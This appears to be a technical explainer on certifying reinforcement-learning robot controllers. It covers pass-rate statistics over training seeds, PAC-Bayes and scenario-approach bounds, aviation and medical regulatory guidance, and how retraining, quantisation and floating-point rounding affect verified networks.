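Suppose the warehouse team trains n controllers with independent random seeds, and the verifier proves the property for all of them. If the pass rate is p, the probability of this result is pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 299,

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

A recipe with a pass rate below 99% would produce 299 passes in a row less than 5% of the time, so 299 passes out of 299 support a pass rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. To support a pass rate of at least p with the same confidence, the team needs n passes in a row, where n is the smallest whole number for which pⁿ is at most 0.05. This is roughly 3/(1 − p). A pass rate of 95% takes 59 runs, and 99.9% takes 2,995, all of which must pass.

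The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses, not the probability that this particular recipe has a pass rate above 99%. That probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand.

If the team decides in advance to tolerate one violation, it needs 473 runs for the same claim, and if it tolerates two, it needs 628. It has to choose before it starts because extending the experiment after a violation gives a recipe a second chance to pass. If the team plans 299 runs but extends to 473 if it sees one violation, a recipe with a pass rate just under 99% has about a 7.6% chance of being approved, up from 5%.

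When some controllers pass and others fail, the team can calculate a range of plausible pass rates. Three passes in 300 independent runs would give a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the true pass rate were at the lower end, three or more passes would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

Most studies train far fewer models. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports ten independent trials per task for a system in which language models design a robot's training. Ten successes in ten trials give an interval of 72% to 100% for the probability that a new trial succeeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds, which gives an interval of 92.9% to 100% if all 50 succeed. Both papers count successes in simulation instead of proofs, but the reasoning is the same.

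Comparing average scores takes fewer seeds than estimating a pass rate. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the margin of error on the final score fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 22% with five, and shrank little with more. But five passes out of five show only that the pass rate is at least about 55%, at 95% confidence.

### Which runs count

These calculations assume that the verified models and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution. The colonoscopy pool, in which three of 300 L-PPO controllers passed, does not meet this condition because Corsi and colleagues selected the 300 for their success. An ordinary new run may well not be as successful, so the interval of 0.2% to 2.9% does not apply to it.

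A team can avoid this problem by making the selection part of the recipe. If it keeps only the controllers with a training success rate of at least 96%, they are independent draws from the combined process of training and filtering. The resulting pass rate applies to future controllers that meet the same threshold. A fixed threshold is easier to apply to a single new run than a rule that keeps the best 300.

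Extra checkpoints from one seed, like those in the Turtlebot pool, and extra test episodes do not add independent training runs. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten seeds for each method, selects one checkpoint per seed, and tests each checkpoint for 1,000 episodes. The 10,000 episodes measure those ten controllers precisely, but ten controllers are a small sample of what the recipe can produce. If one controller failed in every episode and the other nine never failed, the pooled safety rate would be 90%. The paper also reports the lowest safety rate of any seed, which would reveal the bad controller.

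Anything the runs share counts as part of the recipe. If all 299 start from the same pretrained network, for example, the result does not extend to runs that start from a different one.

### Timeouts

Suppose 299 runs give 289 proofs, ten timeouts and no violations. The team should count the timeouts as failures to pass, because the networks that are hard to verify may also be the ones most likely to be unsafe. The results then support a pass rate of about 94.4%. Dropping the timeouts would leave 289 passes out of 289, which would seem to support a rate of about 99%.

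This figure is also a lower bound on the share of controllers that are actually safe, since a controller can be safe without a proof. Counting every timeout as safe gives an upper bound on that share. The two bounds are far apart when many queries time out, as with the full-circle checks on DDQN controllers.

The team can rerun the unfinished queries with a longer time limit without invalidating the lower bound on the share of safe controllers, because the number of correct proofs cannot exceed the number of safe controllers.

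### What a pass rate predicts

A high pass rate predicts that the next controller trained with the same recipe will probably pass verification, but it does not certify any controller that nobody has verified. If the pass rate is exactly 99% and a company trains 50 more controllers, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would not pass, and the pass rate does not identify which. Changing the reward, the simulator or the stopping rule creates a new recipe, so the old estimate no longer applies.

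The alternative is to verify every controller before deployment and retrain after each failure. If attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, this takes 1/p trainings on average. With a pass rate of 1%, that is 100 trainings, but the team would need to plan for 299 to have a 95% chance of at least one pass. An interval of 0.2% to 2.9% for the pass rate corresponds to an average of about 35 to nearly 500 trainings.

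To compare the costs, let T be the time to train one controller and V the time to verify it, and suppose that every run passes. For k deployed controllers, verifying each one takes k(T + V) in total. Certifying the recipe at 99% takes 299(T + V) at the start and then T per controller. It takes less time overall only if

k > 299(1 + T/V).

If training takes ten hours and verification takes one, certification saves time only if the team deploys more than 3,289 controllers. The threshold is lower if some of the 299 verified controllers go into service. Certification also gives a weaker guarantee than verifying every controller, since up to 1% of later controllers could be unsafe.

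When verification takes only minutes, the team should verify each controller. Certifying the recipe makes more sense when approval has to cover controllers that nobody has trained yet. If the robots keep learning in service, the certification runs would have to include the same kind of continued learning.

### Choosing one model

If the verifier is sound, a team can train 300 controllers and deploy the only one that passes. The proof holds no matter how many controllers the team rejected, but it covers only the properties the team checked.

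Verifier bugs matter more when the pass rate is low. Suppose 1% of controllers are safe and the verifier passes all of them, but it also wrongly passes one in 1,000 unsafe controllers. About 9% of the controllers that pass would be unsafe. Checking the chosen controller with a second, independently written verifier would reduce this risk.

Selection is a bigger problem when the check is a statistical test. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of failure per episode, and a controller qualifies by completing 299 random episodes without a failure. A controller with a true failure rate slightly above 1% has almost a 5% chance of qualifying. If the team tests 100 such controllers, there is a 99% chance that at least one will qualify, although none of them meets the limit.

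The simplest remedy is to test the chosen controller again on 299 new episodes. Alternatively, the team can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the 100 controllers, which raises the requirement to 757 episodes each. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of adjustment when comparing methods. Choosing the best of nine configurations, each guaranteed with 99% confidence, reduces the overall confidence to 91%.

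### Statistical tests of one policy

Most statistical verification of robot controllers concerns a single trained policy. The weights stay fixed, and the randomness comes from starting states, sensor noise and other disturbances. The calculation is the same as for a pass rate across training runs, except that it counts episodes instead of runs.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for customers who can query a supplier's controller but cannot see its weights. An episode counts as a failure if the controller misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a controller cannot appear safe by ending episodes early. The method uses the number of failures to compute an upper bound on the failure probability, and accepts the controller only if the bound is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5% and 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure would be enough.

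The episodes have to be independent, which is easy to arrange in a simulator that resets completely each time but harder with physical robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Even with independent trials, 20 successes in 20 attempts establish only that the success rate is at least 83.2%.

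The survey also describes a sequential test for comparing two policies. The test lets researchers stop early without raising the error rate, and it reduced the number of trials by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to measures other than success or failure. Both methods compare particular policies, not training recipes. In principle, a similar test could let a team add training runs without the problem described earlier.

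*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes a program that builds testing into training. The program trains a policy on a set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a series of disturbances, and then tests it on new random ones. If the policy fails any, the program adds the failed scenarios to the training set, trains further and restarts the test. A policy that passes has at most a 1% chance of violating a requirement, with 99% confidence. The program then enlarges the set of starting states and repeats the process.

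They compared the results with four versions of the SAC algorithm on pole balancing and on flying a quadrotor. The table shows how often each policy violated the safety limits in simulation on the original set of starting states:

| Method | Pole balancing | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Training with built-in tests | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 8.58% |
| SAC with a stability reward | 2.57% | 5.26% |
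| SAC with a safety constraint | 2.55% | 47.62% |
| SAC correcting a simple controller | 4.97% | 14.60% |

The SAC policies had all converged to comparable returns, so training scores did not reveal these differences.

The guarantee covers only the final policy, and any further training requires a new test. Repeated testing also raises the chance that a bad policy passes. If each test has a 1% chance of wrongly passing a bad policy, the chance of at least one wrong pass in ten tests could be up to 10%, so a strict guarantee would have to account for the number of tests.

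### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives guarantees for a probability distribution over controllers. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) applied it to robots that have to work in new environments, such as rooms with different obstacles.

The designer first chooses a distribution P₀ over controllers, called the *prior*, without looking at the data. The robot then trains on N environments drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and the algorithm returns a new distribution P, the *posterior*. For each use, the robot draws a controller at random from P. Every run has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

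C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

C(P) is the expected cost over new environments and over controllers drawn from P. Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the training environments. KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior P₀. The bound is therefore looser when the posterior P is far from the prior, even if P fits the training environments closely.

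In one simulation, a wheeled robot chose among 50 simple steering rules to avoid obstacles. With 100 training environments and a slightly tighter version of the bound, Majumdar and colleagues could guarantee an average success rate of at least 82.2% with 99% confidence. Tests in 100,000 environments put the true rate at about 91.3%. With 10,000 training environments, the guarantee rose to 90.4%. For a neural network that controlled a robot arm to grasp objects, training on 2,000 objects guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6%, and the arm grasped 82% of 1,000 new objects.

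These guarantees concern averages. A distribution that puts 5% of its weight on controllers that always crash and 95% on controllers that never do has an expected cost of 0.05, so a low bound doesn't rule out some very dangerous controllers. The bound also gives no guarantee for one fixed network when the prior is a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, because the KL term is then infinite. Majumdar and colleagues leave guarantees for deterministic policies to future work.

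The posterior describes random variation in the weights around one training result, much like the Bayesian networks discussed earlier, rather than the distribution that new seeds produce. If the team retrains with another seed, it gets a new posterior and has to compute that posterior's training cost and KL term. But the inequality holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so as long as the prior and the training environments stay the same, the team can compare many training runs and choose the one with the lowest bound without reducing the confidence level.

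*PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Luo, Pu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering several seeds. The researchers trained ten small networks for a mobile robot from independent initial weights, then froze them. Their algorithm learnt from new data how often to use each network, which lowered the average cost compared with choosing among the ten at random. The bound applies to the average cost of drawing from these ten networks and does not cover an eleventh network. Luo and colleagues describe it as conservative for this robot because it allows for worst-case growth in the robot's state.

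In principle, a team could use the recipe's own distribution of trained models as both prior and posterior, which would make the KL term zero. The team would have to evaluate the models in environments not used in training and estimate their average cost from a sample of seeds. The guarantee would cover future seeds only on average.

### The scenario approach

Engineers can also use the same random samples to design a controller and bound its failure rate. In the *scenario approach*, they draw N independent scenarios and choose the best design that meets the requirement in all of them. The theory bounds the probability that this design fails in a new scenario.

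Suppose the warehouse team simulates braking on 299 random combinations of load and floor surface, and sets the robot's safety distance to the shortest that works in all of them. With 95% confidence, that distance will be too short in at most 1% of new cases. The number is again 299 because a single scenario, the one with the longest braking distance, determines the safety distance.

More complicated designs can depend on more scenarios. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) explains that in the standard theory, the number of scenarios that determine the solution cannot exceed the number of quantities the designer chooses. In convex problems, where any local optimum is also a global one, a designer choosing two quantities needs up to 473 scenarios for the same guarantee, and one choosing three needs up to 628. Training a neural network is a nonconvex problem with hundreds of weights or more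 to choose.

Pick-to-Learn, the method of Paccagnan and colleagues, works with any training algorithm. It starts with an initial controller and finds the scenario in which the controller violates the requirement most badly. It adds this scenario to the training set, retrains the controller and repeats this until the controller meets the requirement in all the scenarios it has not trained on. The fewer scenarios the training set contains by then, the lower the bound on the probability of failure. The method doesn't require separate test data.

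*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also uses the scenario approach for a guarantee about one finished controller, which is paired with a neural network that certifies its safety. The certificate's conditions may fail in a very small part of the state space, but the bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely assumes they hold everywhere.

Retraining with Pick-to-Learn and a new seed gives a new controller with its own bound, which may be better or worse than the last. If the team tries m seeds and keeps the best controller, its confidence in that controller's bound falls from 1 − δ to 1 − mδ. But the bound depends only logarithmically on δ, so choosing a very small δ loosens it slightly. With δ set to one in a million, the team could try 100 seeds and still have 99.99% confidence in the chosen controller's bound.

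## What regulators certify and what happens after retraining

Regulators approve products that each contain one particular network. In aviation, the approval covers a fixed set of weights running on specified hardware and software, but regulators also ask for evidence of how the developer trained those weights. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for later retraining along with the device.

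Most aviation guidance covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers. Guidance for reinforcement learning is still in draft.

### European aviation guidance

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, set out its expectations in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them.

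Applicants have to show that training is reproducible. EASA suggests choosing a type of model that is complex enough to fit the data, but not so complex that its errors vary widely between training samples. Repeated training should then give similar average errors. But networks with similar average errors may not all satisfy a given property, as the Turtlebot pool showed.

EASA also asks for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, meaning how much the trained network changes when the training conditions do. Its main example is a change in the data, such as labelling errors, but applicants may also consider random initialisation. Training with several seeds would test this directly, although the objective does not set a minimum number of runs or a pass rate.

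A separate objective covers the stability of the finished network. The applicant has to check how small disturbances to the inputs, such as sensor noise, affect the output throughout the intended operating conditions. The results apply to one set of weights, so the applicant has to repeat the checks after retraining.

EASA expects applicants to identify each version, control changes and keep the data sets and data-processing tools. They also have to record how they choose the initial weights. If a team also records the random seed and software versions, it may be able to recreate the approved network exactly. Comparing hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the two weight files would confirm that they match.

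*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that EASA is mainly concerned with the static network that runs on the aircraft. A developer who changes the hardware or the development environment has to work out which evidence the change affects, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

EASA can make its otherwise non-binding guidance a requirement for a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, which adds requirements where the ordinary certification rules do not cover a new kind of design. Under it, applicants must show that they meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the guidance (2021).

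EASA is also preparing general rules. Its notice NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA (2026) has also released a draft third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning.

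### The FAA and a joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. In its 2024 roadmap, it separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Urban Air Mobility News reports that developers of learned AI can complete safety assurance during design and validation. Monitoring continues once the system is in service.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. This network was level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process,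 and test results. Collins and the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance and recorded it in an issue paper. A retrained network could presumably use the same method, but it would need its own test results.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a common standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their committee presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed, and it excludes levels A and B. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. On this view, a retrained network is new software that nobody has qualified yet.

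### Change plans for medical devices

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get future changes approved in advance. Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) summarises the plan's three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The second part includes the retraining procedure and the performance evaluation.

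For example, the manufacturer of a network that detects irregular heartbeats might plan to retrain it once a year on new recordings. The manufacturer could commit to releasing each new version only if that version detects at least 95% of cases in an independent test set.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The manufacturer still has to test every retrained network. A similar plan for a robot could require a proof of each safety property before release.

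The table gives the status of each document. The dates for the joint standard come from EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the committee's current work.

| Document | Status | Learning methods covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, second issue | Published in 2024; not binding in itself | Mainly supervised, some unsupervised |
| EASA guidance, third issue | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning |
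| EASA specifications (NPA 2025-07) | Proposed rules | Supervised and unsupervised |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Supervised only; report on reinforcement learning due in June 2027 |
| FAA roadmap | Published strategy; issue papers settle individual cases | Fixed models first |
| FDA change plans | Final guidance; a plan applies to a device once authorised | AI-enabled device software in general |

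### An approved controller retrained with a new seed

Suppose a regulator has approved the warehouse robot's controller on the basis of a proof, simulations and tests on the real robot. The team then retrains it with the same code and a new seed, hoping for shorter routes. Some of the old evidence still applies:

| Evidence | After retraining | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Still valid | The robot's task has not changed |
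| Environment model | Still valid | The robot and warehouse must be the same |
| Encoding of the properties for the verifier | Usually valid | Inputs and outputs must have the same scaling |
| Evidence that the verifier is reliable | Still valid | The team must use the same version |
| Measurements of computing time | Probably valid | The architecture, program and hardware must be the same |
| Proof about the network | Needed again | It used the old weights |
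| Noise and robustness tests | Needed again | They measured the old network's outputs |
| Check that the deployed network matches the trained one | Needed again | Rounding affects the new weights differently |
| Tests of the whole robot | Needed again | The robot may take different routes |

The same property can need a different encoding after retraining. Many training programs rescale each observation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured during training. Suppose the distances in the first run had a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A distance of 0.2 then becomes (0.2 − 0.6)/0.2 = −2, so the verifier has to check scaled inputs up to −2. If the second run has a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation, −2 corresponds to a distance of only 0.1. With the old limit, the verifier would not check distances between 0.1 and 0.2 and could report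 a proof for an unsafe controller.

The team can reuse its test scenarios, but if it tries many seeds, a controller may pass by luck. EASA warns that returning to training after a disappointing test can invalidate the test data, so the applicant may have to collect a new set.

Physical tests are likely to take longer than a new single-step proof, because the robot has to drive through the scenarios again. The team can reduce the total work by preparing before the first approval. A shield would spare the team a new proof, and so would a certified weight region if the new weights stay inside it, but neither replaces the tests of whether the robot does its job. An agreed change plan would specify which tests the new controller must pass and who has to approve the result. Pass-rate evidence would help the team estimate how many training runs it needs.

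### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Even without retraining, the network on the robot may differ from the one the verifier checked. Developers often convert a trained network to another file format, reduce the precision of its weights and compile it for a particular processor.

Reducing precision, or *quantisation*, changes the weights directly. Take the toy controller from earlier with c = 0.05:

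f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.25) + 0.05 · ReLU(0.1 − x) − 0.01.

The controller moves the robot forward when f(x) is above 0 and satisfies the property "never move forward for x in [0, 0.2]". Its highest output in that range is 0.05 × 0.1 − 0.01 = −0.005, at x = 0. If the robot's processor stores each number in eight bits, in steps of 1/32, rounding to the nearest step changes 0.05 to 0.0625, 0.1 to 0.09375 and 0.01 to 0. The output at x = 0 becomes 0.0625 × 0.09375, or about 0.006, so the robot drives into the obstacle. With steps of 1/128, the property would still hold.

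The team can verify the rounded network directly, or bound its difference from the original and compare that bound with the margin. EASA asks applicants to document any quantisation after training and assess its effect. For later conversions, applicants have to set a tolerance for how far the deployed network's outputs may differ from the trained network's. A tolerance protects a safety property only if it is smaller than the margin. For the toy controller, a tolerance of 0.01 would be too loose, since a rise of just over 0.005 makes it unsafe.

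Compilation can change a network's output without changing any weights. A compiler may reorder additions or use a faster method for multiplying, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but rounds differently. EASA expects applicants to verify that these steps have not damaged the network's required properties, and suggests formal methods for this. Applicants also have to assess differences between the training and deployment platforms, unless they verify all the properties on the deployment platform.

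Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can be large when a calculation mixes very large and very small numbers. Suppose a controller gives "forward" a score of 0.5 and computes the score for "left" as

(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

In exact arithmetic, "left" scores 1 and the robot turns. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect, "left" scores 0, and the robot drives forward. If the processor subtracts the large numbers before adding 1, the score is 1. A proof in exact arithmetic would therefore hold only if the program subtracts first.

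Trained networks rarely have weights like these, but they can still fail after a verifier has certified them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs that disproved a verifier's claims that an already trained network was robust to small input changes. They also constructed networks that made another type of verifier give wrong results. The search is more relevant to deployed controllers because it shows that a proof can fail even for a network that nobody designed to fool the verifier.

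*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the exact-arithmetic network is the wrong target for verification because the device does not run it. The program itself is a better target, but common exchange formats such as ONNX omit details that affect rounding, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains. Some researchers therefore write the whole calculation in C and apply software verification tools to it.

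Another option is to bound the rounding error and prove that the property holds by a margin larger than that bound. With 32-bit arithmetic, the toy controller's rounding error is less than one millionth, far below its margin of 0.005. This approach works less well for large networks, where the bound on the error grows, and for properties that hold only by a small margin.

Learning after deployment is a more serious problem because each update changes the robot's weights. The FAA warns in its roadmap that systems that keep learning may adapt in ways that weaken their original safety profile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. EASA said in its 2024 guidance that it would not yet accept learning in operation.

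### Process-based assurance

Aviation regulators have long relied on evidence about how developers specify, build and test their software. Extending this approach to neural networks has supporters and critics.

Supporters argue that tests of the finished network are not enough. In conventional software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that this measure means little for a neural network, because a single test can exercise every neuron. Formal proofs help, but EASA considers current methods limited to local evaluations, which cover small regions around particular inputs. That assessment is more accurate for large networks than for small controllers, where verifiers can cover wide ranges of inputs.

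A proof also can't reveal that the team forgot a requirement or trained the robot in an unrealistic simulator, but reviewing the development process might. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) argues that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Good records also help engineers trace a fault to its cause, which may also affect later versions.

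*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing process for machine learning, to reinforcement learning. The adapted process guides developers in building a structured argument that their system is safe and revising that argument as they develop the system. The paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision.

Critics object that a careful process can still produce an unsafe network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft joint standard focuses too much on development and too little on evaluating the deployed model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to input changes, then show that the deployed system meets them. An engineer at Collins similarly argues in Autonomy Global's *Certifying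 the Future* that a feature should be judged by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network.

Evaluating a finished model can reveal faults, as a formal check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network did. Cofer (2023) reports that the analysis, which used the verifier Marabou, confirmed the expected behaviour that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. The analysis also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A full certification process might also have caught this fault, since it includes tests of the finished network.

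Most proposals combine tests of each trained model with records of its development. EASA requires both, so the dispute is mainly about emphasis. After retraining with a new seed, the development records remain largely valid but the test results do not. A team that relied mostly on the records could therefore approve the new controller with little further work, even if it was unsafe.

*Overarching Properties* avoid prescribing a particular process. The developer must argue that the stated requirements capture what users need, that the product meets them, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply this approach to a system that helps an aircraft line up with a runway. Such an argument can use a formal proof as evidence that the product meets a requirement, but a new network would need new evidence for that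 step.

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025) proposes six stages for qualifying reinforcement learning agents. In the first three, the team sets the requirements, builds the algorithm and simulator, and defines the rewards and safety requirements. In the last three, it trains its agents, evaluates each one, and compares them to decide which to qualify. If only the random seed changed, the team could keep its work from the first three stages but would have to repeat the last three.
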